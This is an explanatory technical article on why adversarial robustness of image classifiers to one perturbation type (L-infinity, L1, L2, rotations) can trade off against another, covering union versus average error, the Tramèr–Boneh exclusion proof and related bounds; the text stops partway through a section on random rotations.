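# Why robustness to one perturbation type can trade off against another

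## Perturbation types, robust accuracy and three meanings of a trade-off

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it while a person still sees the same thing. Most research concerns image classifiers. Researchers can train a classifier to resist one kind of alteration fairly well, but this resistance often doesn't carry over to other kinds. Networks trained to resist several kinds at once have tended to resist each one less well than a network trained against that kind alone. Researchers still disagree about whether this loss of robustness comes from the images themselves or from the way people build, train and test networks, partly because "trade-off" can refer to several different claims.

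### One classifier and three attackers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph "horse", and an attacker wants it to give a different label.

One attacker may change all 3,072 numbers in the photograph, each by at most 8/255, which is hard to see. Another may change any of the numbers as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 12, for example by changing only twelve numbers, each from 0 to 1. A third may rotate the photograph by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels, but leaves the colours as they are.

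Norms measure the changes that the two pixel-editing attackers make. Write *r* for the list of differences between the altered and the original photograph. Then

$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i |r_i|,\qquad \|r\|_1=\sum_i |r_i|,\qquad \|r\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all changes, and the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. The perturbation set *S* contains every change an attacker may make, and its size limit ε is called the budget. Common budgets on CIFAR-10, also used in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The L-infinity and L1 sets differ greatly. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 gives an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 uses only a twelfth of the L1 budget but is about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

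Rotations and shifts fit none of these norms well. A slightly turned horse looks the same to a person, but nearly every pixel value has changed, so the distance in any Lp norm can be large. Yet three numbers (an angle and two offsets) describe the whole attack, so an attacker can try a grid of them. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical offsets, or 775 combinations per image. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93% to 3%, and a network trained to resist L-infinity changes kept only 6%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the L-infinity-trained network did worse under the grid attack than the ordinary one, with 1% accuracy compared with 26%.

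The training method in question is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S} L(\theta,\,x+r,\,y)\Big].$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, θ the network's parameters and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging allowed change. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low despite that change. Mądry and his co-authors used projected gradient descent to approximate the inner maximum. This attack computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back into *S* if the step went outside it, and repeats.

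Training with a single perturbation set gives a specialist model. A joint model can be trained by taking the inner maximum over several sets together or by averaging the worst-case loss from each set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack tried. Attacks may miss damaging changes, so this measured share is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

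### Average error and union error

With two or more perturbation sets there is more than one way to keep score. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, started from the error of a classifier *f* against one set,

$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+r)\neq y\}\Big],$$

which is the share of inputs for which some allowed change produces a wrong label. From this they built two scores for sets *S*₁ to *S*ₙ:

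$$R_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(f;S_i),\qquad R_{\text{union}}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n).$$

Average error is the mean of a model's error rates against attackers who each use one perturbation type. Union error is its error rate against an attacker who can choose, for each image, whichever type works.

Suppose we test a classifier on ten images, and the L-infinity attack fools it on four and the L1 attack on three. The average error is 35% regardless of which images those are, but the union error depends on how many images both attacks fool it on.

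| L-infinity attack fools | L1 attack fools | Average error | Union error |
|---|---|---|---|
| images 1, 2, 3, 4 | images 1, 2, 3 | 35% | 40% |
| images 1, 2, 3, 4 | images 4, 5, 6 | 35% | 60% |
| images 1, 2, 3, 4 | images 5, 6, 7 | 35% | 70% |

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, accordingly split the union error into the error against the more damaging of the two attacks and what they call the alignment error, the share of inputs that withstand that attack but not the other. In the table, the alignment error is 0, 20 and 30 percentage points.

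Union error is the natural measure for security, because a real attacker has no reason to reveal the perturbation type in advance. Average error is useful in proofs because it never exceeds union error, so a proof that every classifier has high average error also shows that every classifier has high union error.

Published results do not always distinguish union accuracy from average accuracy. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports a "union" robustness of 60.68% for its best CIFAR-10 network, but defines this figure as the mean of the network's accuracies under L-infinity attack (53.29%) and L2 attack (68.07%). Union accuracy in the usual sense cannot be higher than the lowest single accuracy, as *S2O* (2026), another paper on training methods, points out. The two published accuracies show only that this network's union accuracy is between 21% and 53%.

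### Three claims under one word

A specialist's weakness against an attack that was not in its training does not establish a trade-off, because a different network might resist both attacks. The trade-off between perturbation types is also separate from the better-known one between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images, which is itself large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 96 of 98 CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training to ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On clean images, those 96 were on average 7.6 points less accurate than their counterparts.

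The remaining claim, about resisting two perturbation types at once, has three versions of different strength: exclusion, unavoidable accuracy loss and observed accuracy loss.

Exclusion means that no classifier does better than chance on average across the two perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh coined the term "mutually exclusive perturbations" and proved that L-infinity and L1 perturbations are mutually exclusive on a simple artificial distribution. Their definition sets the threshold at an average error of 1/|C|, where |C| is the number of classes. This equals the error rate of random guessing when there are two classes, as in their theorems. With ten classes, random guessing is wrong nine times in ten, so the threshold that matches chance for any number of classes is 1 − 1/|C|.

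Exclusion is a claim about every possible classifier, so only a proof can establish it, but a single good classifier can refute it. Tramèr and Boneh trained a joint CIFAR-10 network with an average accuracy of 64.1% against L-infinity changes of 4/255 and L1 changes of about 7.8, where guessing would give 10%. Their attacks may have missed some of the network's weak points, but exclusion could hold for these photographs at these budgets only if the attacks had missed most of them.

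The claim of unavoidable cost is weaker. It allows a classifier that resists both types reasonably well, and holds only that the best such classifier is worse than the best specialists:

$$\min_f R_{\text{union}}(f;S_1,S_2)\;>\;\max\Big\{\min_f R(f;S_1),\;\min_f R(f;S_2)\Big\}.$$

Each minimum is taken over all classifiers, so this claim doesn't depend on training either. One can try to prove the inequality for an artificial distribution, but for real photographs the evidence has to come from how the images are positioned relative to one another. Suppose an allowed L-infinity change to a horse and an allowed L1 change to a deer produce the same picture. A classifier gives that picture one label, so it fails on either the horse or the deer. If no two L-infinity changes collide in this way, and no two L1 changes do, each specialist can get both animals right but the joint classifier cannot.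 Enough such pairs in a dataset would make some loss of robust accuracy unavoidable there, however large the network.

An observed trade-off means that, among the networks people actually train, the joint network does worse than the specialists. Experiments are the right evidence for this, provided that they use strong attacks and give the joint network and the specialists the same architecture, data and computing time. Such experiments don't identify the cause. The data may make this gap unavoidable, but the network may also be too small, the training set too small for two tasks, the training procedure badly tuned, or the attacks uneven in strength.

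Exclusion implies an unavoidable cost wherever specialists can beat chance, but an unavoidable cost does not imply exclusion, and an observed cost implies neither. Papers often move from one of these claims to another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, cite mutually exclusive perturbations as "a fundamental limitation" and then present measurements meant to quantify the conflict. They took one CIFAR-10 network with L-infinity training, trained it further for three epochs (passes through the training data) on one attack at a time, and recorded how its robust accuracy against the other attacks changed. The changes added up to a small net loss, which is a narrow kind of observed cost because it measures how a single network changes when its training switches from one attack to the next. The changes were also asymmetric.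 Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most attacks that imitate fog, blur and the like, while training on most of those attacks reduced Lp robustness. Exclusion is symmetric by definition, so this asymmetry must come from the training.

### The gap to the specialists

A high union error does not by itself reveal a conflict, although Jiang and colleagues read a larger union error as a larger trade-off. A badly trained network has a high union error too, and so may a good network on a hard dataset. A measure of the cost needs a reference point, and the usual one is the performance of the specialists:

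$$\text{gap}=\min_i\,(\text{accuracy of specialist } i \text{ on its own type})\;-\;\text{union accuracy of the joint model}.$$

The weakest specialist's accuracy is the benchmark for a joint model's union accuracy. Union accuracy cannot exceed the joint model's accuracy on any single perturbation type, and if each specialist is the best possible model for its type, the joint model cannot beat it on that type. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, the L-infinity specialist reached 71.0%, the L1 specialist reached 66.2%, and the better of two joint models reached a union accuracy of 61.1%. The gap is 66.2 − 61.1 = 5.1 points.

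A gap of zero requires more than matching the specialists' accuracy on each type. If two specialists lose four and three of our ten images, and a joint model loses exactly as many to each attack, the joint model has given up nothing on either type. Its gap still ranges from zero in the first row of the table to 30 points in the last, depending on how many of the same images it loses to both attacks. Failures on different images explain little of the 5.1 points. The joint network's average accuracy was 64.1%, only 3 points above its union accuracy, so the two attacks mostly fooled it on the same images. The specialists' accuracies average 68.6%, so the joint network lost an average of 4.5 points on the single types.

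The argument for the ceiling assumes the best possible specialists, but experimenters use trained networks instead. If those networks fall far short of the best possible, the gap no longer measures an unavoidable loss of robust accuracy. Even with the same images, the gap can be zero or negative because the specialists are poor, and it can grow when someone finds a better way to train specialists and nobody applies it to the joint model.

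Specialists are probably not near the limit. In 2017 the L-infinity specialist that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. Among the 98 networks in Bunzel's count, the best reaches 75.28% and the mean is 53.44%, so the average specialist is some 20 points below the best. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted curves to results from networks of many sizes, with training sets of varying size and quality, and projected that accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its official label. Both figures are rough. The projection extends one family of methods far beyond the computing power anyone has used. The attacked images were chosen to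 fool a network, so the human score doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. If both estimates are right, the best L-infinity specialist is about 15 points below its limit, three times the gap that Tramèr and Boneh measured in their easier setting.

The assumption matters less for an observed loss of accuracy, as long as the comparison is fair. Jiang and Singh trained an 18-layer joint network to a union accuracy of 44.6%, about 30 points below the 75.28% of the leading L-infinity specialist. That gap isn't a fair measure of the loss, because the specialist has 94 layers and because the comparison ignores the L1 and L2 specialists, either of which could be the weakest and so set the benchmark.

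## A distribution on which L-infinity and L1 robustness exclude each other

Nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do on real photographs, but researchers can often calculate this for an artificial distribution because they know the probability of every input. Tramèr and Boneh used such a distribution to prove that L-infinity and L1 robustness can be mutually exclusive. A simpler version of the conflict appears in linear classifiers.

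### Linear classifiers and dual norms

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input *x* by a fixed weight from *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. On an input with label *y*, its margin is *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), which is positive when the output is correct. An attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

An L-infinity attacker with budget ε may move every number by ε. The best attack moves each number in the harmful direction, which takes ε|*w*ᵢ| off the margin per number, or ε times the L1 norm of the weights in total. An L1 attacker has to divide ε among the numbers. A unit of change does the most damage where the weight is largest, so the best attack spends the whole budget there and takes off ε times the L-infinity norm of the weights:

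$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w^\top r|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \max_{\|r\|_1\le\varepsilon}|w^\top r|=\varepsilon\|w\|_\infty.$$

Mathematicians call two norms that pair up in this way dual. The L2 norm is its own dual.

Suppose one feature of the input has an average value of *y*, and a hundred others have an average of 0.1*y*. One classifier gives the single feature a weight of 1, and another gives each of the hundred a weight of 0.1. Both have an average margin of 1. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.2 reduces the first classifier's margin by 0.2 and the second's by 2, which is enough to reverse the second's usual answer. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 reduces the first's margin by 2 and the second's by only 0.2. So a few large weights on strong features help against L-infinity attacks, while many small weights help against L1 attacks.

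The same pairing appears in training. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training penalises large weights as well as errors and narrow margins. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty on the weights is equivalent to training against worst-case changes to the data. Under mild conditions, the two problems

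$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|u_i\|_*\le c}\;\sum_i\big(1-y_i(w^\top(x_i-u_i)+b)\big)_+\quad\text{and}\quad \min_{w,b}\; c\|w\|+\sum_i\big(1-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)\big)_+$$

have the same solution. Here *u*ᵢ is the change to training example *i*, the subscript + replaces negative values with zero, and the starred norm is the dual of the norm on the weights. The budget *c* is a total for the whole training set, whereas adversarial training sets a limit for each example.

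Demontis, Russu and colleagues applied this to security in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). A designer should penalise the largest weight if they expect L1 changes, which pushes the weights towards equal size, and the sum of the weights' absolute values if they expect L-infinity changes, which sets many weights to zero. The team tested a spam filter that looked for 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files that counted 114 keywords. Their simulated attacker altered as few words or keywords as possible, and the classifier that penalised the largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. They also ran L1 and L2 attacks on handwritten digits but no L-infinity attacks, so their experiments support only the advice for L1 changes, and the advice for L-infinity changes rests on the formula.

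A classifier with a curved boundary might still escape the conflict. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that when two equally likely classes are Gaussians of the same shape with opposite means, a linear classifier is optimal against any attacker with a convex, symmetric perturbation set, such as a norm ball. This result doesn't cover an attacker who can choose between an L-infinity ball and an L1 ball, because the union of the two isn't convex when neither contains the other.

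### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh's proof covers every classifier, curved or not. They took their distribution from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has *d* + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

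The strong feature *x*₀ usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the label. All the features are independent given the label.

If *d* = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200*y* and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. Setting *p*₀ to 97.7% as well makes the two sources of evidence equally accurate.

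Tsipras and colleagues designed the distribution to study how robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. An L-infinity attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η can move the mean of every weak feature from *y*η to −*y*η, so that the weak features point to the wrong label. Any classifier that is nearly perfect on unaltered inputs has to rely on the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to this attack. They proved that a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀). With *p*₀ = 95%, for example, an ordinary accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

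They called *x*₀ a robust feature and the others non-robust. Tramèr and Boneh observed that these labels depend on the attacker. Reversing *x*₀ takes a change of 2 to one number, which is far beyond an L-infinity budget of 0.04 but within an L1 budget of 2. Reversing the weak features takes a change of 0.04 to each of 10,000 numbers, which is within the L-infinity budget but has an L1 norm of 400. Both attacks are small relative to the data. The L-infinity budget is a twenty-fifth of a weak feature's standard deviation, and the L1 budget of 2 compares with a total of about 8,000 for the absolute values in a typical input.

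### The theorem and its proof

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 concerns an L-infinity attacker with budget 2η and an L1 attacker with budget 2. For every classifier *f*,

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;\,S_\infty,S_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

The proof needs only one fixed attack from each perturbation set:

$$r_\infty=(0,\,-2y\eta,\dots,-2y\eta),\qquad r_1=(-2x_0,\,0,\dots,0).$$

The L-infinity attack leaves *x*₀ unchanged and gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The L1 attack leaves the weak features unchanged and replaces *x*₀ with −*x*₀, which gives this strong feature the distribution it would have under the opposite label. After either attack, the strong feature and the weak features point to opposite labels.

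| True label | Attack | *x*₀ is distributed as for label | Weak features are distributed as for label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | L-infinity | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | L-infinity | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | L1 | −1 | +1 |

Only two kinds of ambiguous input appear in the table, and each kind arises from both labels. Let *a* be the probability that *f* answers +1 when *x*₀ fits +1 and the weak features fit −1, and let *b* be the probability that it answers +1 when *x*₀ fits −1 and the weak features fit +1. The two labels are equally common, so

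$$\text{accuracy under } r_\infty=\tfrac12a+\tfrac12(1-b),\qquad \text{accuracy under } r_1=\tfrac12b+\tfrac12(1-a).$$

The sum is 1 for all values of *a* and *b*. If a designer makes the classifier rely more on *x*₀ for ambiguous inputs, its accuracy against the L-infinity attack rises by as much as its accuracy against the L1 attack falls.

Attackers who adapt to the classifier can do at least as much damage as these two fixed attacks, so the worst-case accuracies add up to at most 1 and the average error is at least 1/2. A classifier that always answers +1 achieves this bound, so it cannot be improved. The proof makes no assumption about how *f* works or was trained, so a larger network or more training data would not help.

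### The specialists in numbers

With *d* = 10,000, α = 2 and *p*₀ = 97.7%, four classifiers have the following accuracies under the attacks from the proof.

| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack | L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of *x*₀ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Best classifier for unaltered inputs | 99.5% | 14.1% | 85.9% |
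| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The L-infinity attack shifts each weak feature by 0.04, so their sum shifts by 400. When the label is +1, the sum's mean falls from 200 to −200. After the attack, the sum has the same sign as the label only 2.3% of the time. The L1 attack leaves the sum unchanged but flips the sign of *x*₀, so *x*₀ matches the label only when it didn't before the attack.

The best classifier for unaltered inputs takes the sign of 3.76*x*₀ plus 0.04 times the sum of the weak features, with both weights derived from the probabilities. Using both kinds of evidence raises accuracy on these inputs to 99.5%, but the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks still add up to 100%.

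An adaptive L1 attacker would do slightly better than the table shows. Against the *x*₀ classifier, the attacker can leave the 2.3% of inputs that are already misclassified alone and flip the predictions on the rest, which brings accuracy down to zero. Against the sum classifier, a budget of 2 can shift the sum by only 2, and the sum has a standard deviation of 100, so accuracy falls from 97.7% to 97.6%.

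Both specialists have an average error of 50% under the fixed attacks, the same as the constant classifier, but their union errors are much higher. The *x*₀ classifier misclassifies every input under exactly one of the two attacks, so its union error is 100%. Jiang and colleagues identify this arrangement as the worst case for two norms. The sum classifier's union error is 97.7%, the same as its error under the L-infinity attack, because that attack also succeeds on every input where the L1 attack does. The constant classifier's union error is only 50%.

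### When two perturbation sets conflict

The same reasoning applies whenever one attacker can turn class A into the distribution that another attacker makes from class B. A classifier given an input from this shared distribution cannot determine which class it came from.

One such collision is enough to raise the union error, but the average error depends on whether there is a second one. Suppose L-infinity changes to horses produce the same distribution of pictures as L1 changes to deer, while L1 changes to horses and L-infinity changes to deer remain easy to tell apart. If the two animals are equally common, an attacker who can choose either norm uses L-infinity changes on horses and L1 changes on deer, and any classifier is wrong at least half the time. The average error could be as low as 25%, because a classifier can get the other two combinations of animal and norm right. Tramèr and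 Boneh's distribution has collisions in both directions, so even the average error can't fall below 50%.

Bhagoji and colleagues give an exact formula for the error when collisions affect only some of the inputs. They call two inputs from different classes adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same input. A classifier can get at most one of the two right. Now pair every input of one class with an input of the other, and choose the pairing that leaves as few distinguishable pairs as possible. If *C* is the share of pairs that remain distinguishable, the lowest error any classifier can achieve with two equally common classes is

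$$\min_f R(f;S)=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

The quantity *C* is an optimal transport cost, the lowest total cost of matching one distribution to another, where an indistinguishable pair costs 0 and any other pair costs 1. The theorem concerns a single attacker, which includes one who can choose between two norms, because that attacker's perturbation set is the union of the sets for each norm.

On the distribution with one strong and many weak features, each +1 input can be paired with the −1 input whose *x*₀ has the opposite sign and whose weak features are all 2η lower. An L1 change can reverse *x*₀ in the +1 input, which gives the same point as an L-infinity change that raises the weak features of the −1 input by 2η. The two inputs in every pair can therefore be made indistinguishable, so *C* = 0 and the lowest possible union error is 1/2. Tramèr and Boneh's bound is stronger because it applies to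 the average error.

*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) also expressed the lowest possible two-class error in terms of a transport distance, but left open whether this would work for more classes. Researchers have since found multiclass versions, which *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends from error rates to other measures, including cross-entropy, a common training loss. These results don't change the two-class argument, but they allow similar calculations for datasets with many classes.

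### Other pairs of norms

The theorem also holds for other dual norms. Reversing *x*₀ requires a change of size 2 in every L*p* norm, because only one number changes. Reversing the weak features requires a change of 2η to each of *d* numbers, and its size depends on the norm:

$$2\eta\,d^{1/p}=2\alpha\,d^{\,1/p-1/2}.$$

| Norm | Change needed to reverse *x*₀ | Change needed to reverse the weak features (*d* = 10,000, α = 2) |
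|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 400 |
| L1.5 | 2 | 18.6 |
| L2 | 2 | 4 |
| L3 | 2 | 0.86 |
| L-infinity | 2 | 0.04 |

The norms L*p* and L*q* are dual when 1/*p* + 1/*q* = 1, as with L1.5 and L3. As *d* grows, the perturbation needed to reverse the weak features grows without limit in any L*p* norm with *p* below 2 and shrinks towards zero in the dual norm. The proof works as before if the L1.5 attacker has a budget of 2 and the L3 attacker has a budget of 0.86.

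At *p* = 2, the required perturbation size is 2α regardless of the number of weak features. L2 is its own dual, so there is no second perturbation type for it to conflict with.

L2 robustness can still conflict with L-infinity robustness. The proof requires only one attacker who can reverse *x*₀ and another who can reverse the weak features, and it does not use duality. An L2 budget of 2 is enough to reverse *x*₀, so the bound of 1/2 also applies to L-infinity changes of 2η combined with L2 changes of 2. At α = 2 this means little, since the L2 attacker alone can reduce the sum classifier's accuracy to 50%. But at α = 4, the sum classifier keeps 97.7% accuracy against L2 changes and the *x*₀ classifier keeps 97.7% against L-infinity changes, while no single classifier averages more than 50% across the two.

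Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied L2 and L-infinity robustness on two concentric spheres, with one class on each. The boundary that stays farthest from both classes in L2 distance is a third sphere midway between them. The L2 gap between the inner sphere and the boundary they derived for L-infinity distance shrinks like 1/√*d* as the dimension *d* grows, so small L2 attacks can cross that boundary. They concluded that in general no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms.

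Their spheres don't fully support this conclusion. They measure a boundary's robustness by its distance from the nearest data point, and by that measure the midway sphere is optimal against L-infinity attacks too. In *n* dimensions, spheres of radius *r*₁ and *r*₂ come within (*r*₂ − *r*₁)/√*n* of each other in L-infinity distance, along the diagonals. No boundary between them can stay more than half that distance from both, and the midway sphere stays exactly half. Another boundary could do better only at less exposed points. The example therefore shows that a boundary built for L-infinity attacks can be weak against L2 attacks, but one boundary can still have the best worst-case distance in both norms.

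### What the proof depends on

The exclusion requires each budget to be large enough to reverse its whole group of features. If the L1 budget is below 1, the L1 attacker can't change the sign of *x*₀, and the *x*₀ classifier resists both attacks. Even reducing the L1 budget from 2 to 1.95 removes the exclusion, because a classifier can follow *x*₀ when it lies within 0.04 of +1 or −1 and otherwise follow the sum of the weak features. The L-infinity attacker can't move *x*₀ out of these ranges. The L1 attacker can move it from +1 only as far as −0.95, which is outside both ranges, so the classifier then uses the weak features, which are almost unaffected. This classifier has a union accuracy of about 95%.

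That escape works because *x*₀ takes only two exact values, which makes tampering easy to detect. Joint robustness is also possible with a smaller L-infinity budget. At 1.5η, Tramèr and Boneh found a classifier with a union accuracy of at least 65%, even with the L1 budget raised to 3.

The proof also requires that no feature stays informative under both attacks. Suppose the distribution had one more feature, equal to 3*y* with probability 90% and −3*y* otherwise. Neither attacker could change its sign, so a classifier that used only this feature would be 90% accurate against both. In photographs, large and high-contrast shapes might be such features, and Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 network presumably relies on features like these.

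The independence of *x*₀ and the random variation in the weak features also matters. If that variation depended on *x*₀, reversing one group of features would leave different patterns in the input from reversing the other, and a classifier might use them to tell which attack had taken place.

The 1/|C| threshold in the definition of mutually exclusive perturbations is too low for ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, because two types would count as mutually exclusive even if the best classifier were right 90% of the time against each.

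### From the artificial distribution to photographs

Tramèr and Boneh write that their distribution is much simpler than real data and isn't necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models may rely on superficial statistics of the data that resemble the features in the artificial task, and they suggest that the same conflict may be common in more complex settings. The gap they measured between joint networks and specialists fits this hypothesis, but measuring it doesn't test whether those statistics are the cause.

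Tsipras and colleagues similarly conceded that, by choosing the distribution for their version of the task, they had implicitly assumed that no classifier could be both robust and very accurate. The theorems show what follows from such an assumption, but they don't establish whether it holds for photographs.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) offers another explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and L-infinity robustness. It describes tasks on which a robust classifier exists but must be more complex than an ordinary one, in some examples exponentially more. On these tasks, simple classifiers have to give up either accuracy or robustness, even though a more complex classifier could achieve both. The same could happen with L-infinity and L1 robustness, though the paper's results don't cover trade-offs between perturbation types. In that case,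 a joint network that is too simple would do worse than networks specialized for each type, even though a better joint classifier exists.

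## Proofs for rotations, colour shifts and other pairs

Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem relies on two attackers who can each reverse one group of features. A rotation instead moves pixel values to new places, and a colour change alters many pixels in a few coordinated ways. Researchers have proved that robustness to either can conflict with robustness to L*p* changes, but the proofs differ greatly in strength.

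### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 concerns L-infinity changes and small rotations or translations, on almost the same distribution as before. The features now form a grid, like pixels. All the weak features have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect. A spatial perturbation matters only because it moves the strong feature *x*₀, so Tramèr and Boneh model it as a rearrangement that sends *x*₀ to one of *N* fixed positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give *N* = 7 × 7 = 49.

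They also change *x*₀ from exactly +1 or −1 to a normal distribution with mean *y* and standard deviation 1/α. They call this a technicality, but the proof needs it, because an exact +1 or −1 would be recognisable in any position. With an L-infinity budget of 2η, every classifier *f* then satisfies

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f;\,S_\infty,S_{RT})\;\ge\;\tfrac12-O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt N}\right),$$

where *S*_RT is the set of rotations and translations. The bound approaches exclusion as the number of positions grows.

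Tramèr and Boneh again look for a collision between the two attacks. An L-infinity attack on an input with label −1 leaves *x*₀ near −1 and makes the weak features fit +1. A spatial attack on an input with label +1 would have to produce the same distribution, but it can't change the value of *x*₀. They avoid this problem by using an intermediate distribution with no strong feature, only weak ones that fit +1.

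The attacker first swaps *x*₀ with the feature in a randomly chosen position. The value near +1 is now one of 49 numbers that vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the input looks almost like a draw from the intermediate distribution. An input with a strong feature near −1 hidden in it would look almost the same, so the attacker can act as if the hidden feature indicated label −1. They pick a position whose value could plausibly be that feature and move this value to *x*₀'s original position. The result has nearly the same distribution as the L-infinity attack on label −1, so a classifier can't label both inputs correctly.

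The word "nearly" accounts for the term of order 1/√*N*. The probability of the values in the 49 positions with one hidden strong feature, divided by their probability with none, is an average of 49 terms, one for each place where the feature could be. Each term has a mean of 1 and, for α = 2, a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the average typically differs from 1 by about 1.3/√49, or 0.19. The two distributions therefore differ by about 7% in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. The attack relies on two such approximations, and half of their combined 15% is subtracted from the bound of 50%.

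This rough calculation agrees with the figure Tramèr and Boneh computed by simulation. With *d* ≥ 200, α = 2 and *N* = 49, any single classifier has an average error of about 42.5% or more. Separate classifiers do far better. The sign of *x*₀ has an error of at most 8% under L-infinity attack, and the sign of the sum of the features outside the 49 positions has an error of at most 5% under rotations and translations. With shifts of only one pixel there are nine positions, and the same calculation lowers the bound to roughly a third.

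The conflict depends on *x*₀ not standing out from its neighbours. If its mean were ±10 instead of ±1, a classifier could search the 49 positions for the one large number and read its sign. Neither a small L-infinity change nor a shift would prevent this. An object in a photograph covers many pixels that move together, and convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so they may also be able to find the object after a shift. Theorem 2 therefore applies to photographs only to the extent that networks need cues that a shift makes unrecognisable.

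### Random rotations

In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) define spatial accuracy as the average accuracy over random rotations, which is an easier test than measuring accuracy on the worst rotation for each image.

They kept one strong feature and many weak ones, but gave the weak ones a pattern that a rotation can disturb:

$$X_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad X_t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right),\quad t=1,\dots,d.$$

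Each *c*ₜ is +1 or −1, and together they form a word of a cyclic code, a family of patterns from error-correction theory in which shifting one pattern produces all the others. For example, shifting (+, +, −, +) one place to the left gives (+, −, +, +), which differs from the original in two of four places. A rotation shifts the weak features and leaves the centre pixel, *X*₀, in place. Each quarter turn shifts the weak features by *d*/4 places.

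Their Proposition 1 shows that such rotations can substantially reduce accuracy. For a suitable code and a *p* close to 1/2, the best classifier for unrotated inputs is at least 97% accurate, and so is the best classifier for any one known rotation. But the first classifier is at most 85% accurate on rotated inputs. The true limit is 69%, because at least three eighths of the classifier's weights have the wrong sign after the shift, which reduces the mean of its weighted sum from two standard deviations to at most half of one. The published proof uses too small a variance at this step, but the error doesn't affect the proposition.

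Their Theorem 2 states the trade-off. Write *A*∞ for a classifier's accuracy under L-infinity changes of up to 4/√*d*, and *A*_rot for its accuracy on randomly rotated inputs. The two halves of the theorem amount to one inequality:

$$A_\infty+\frac{1-p}{p}\,A_{\text{rot}}\;\le\;1.$$

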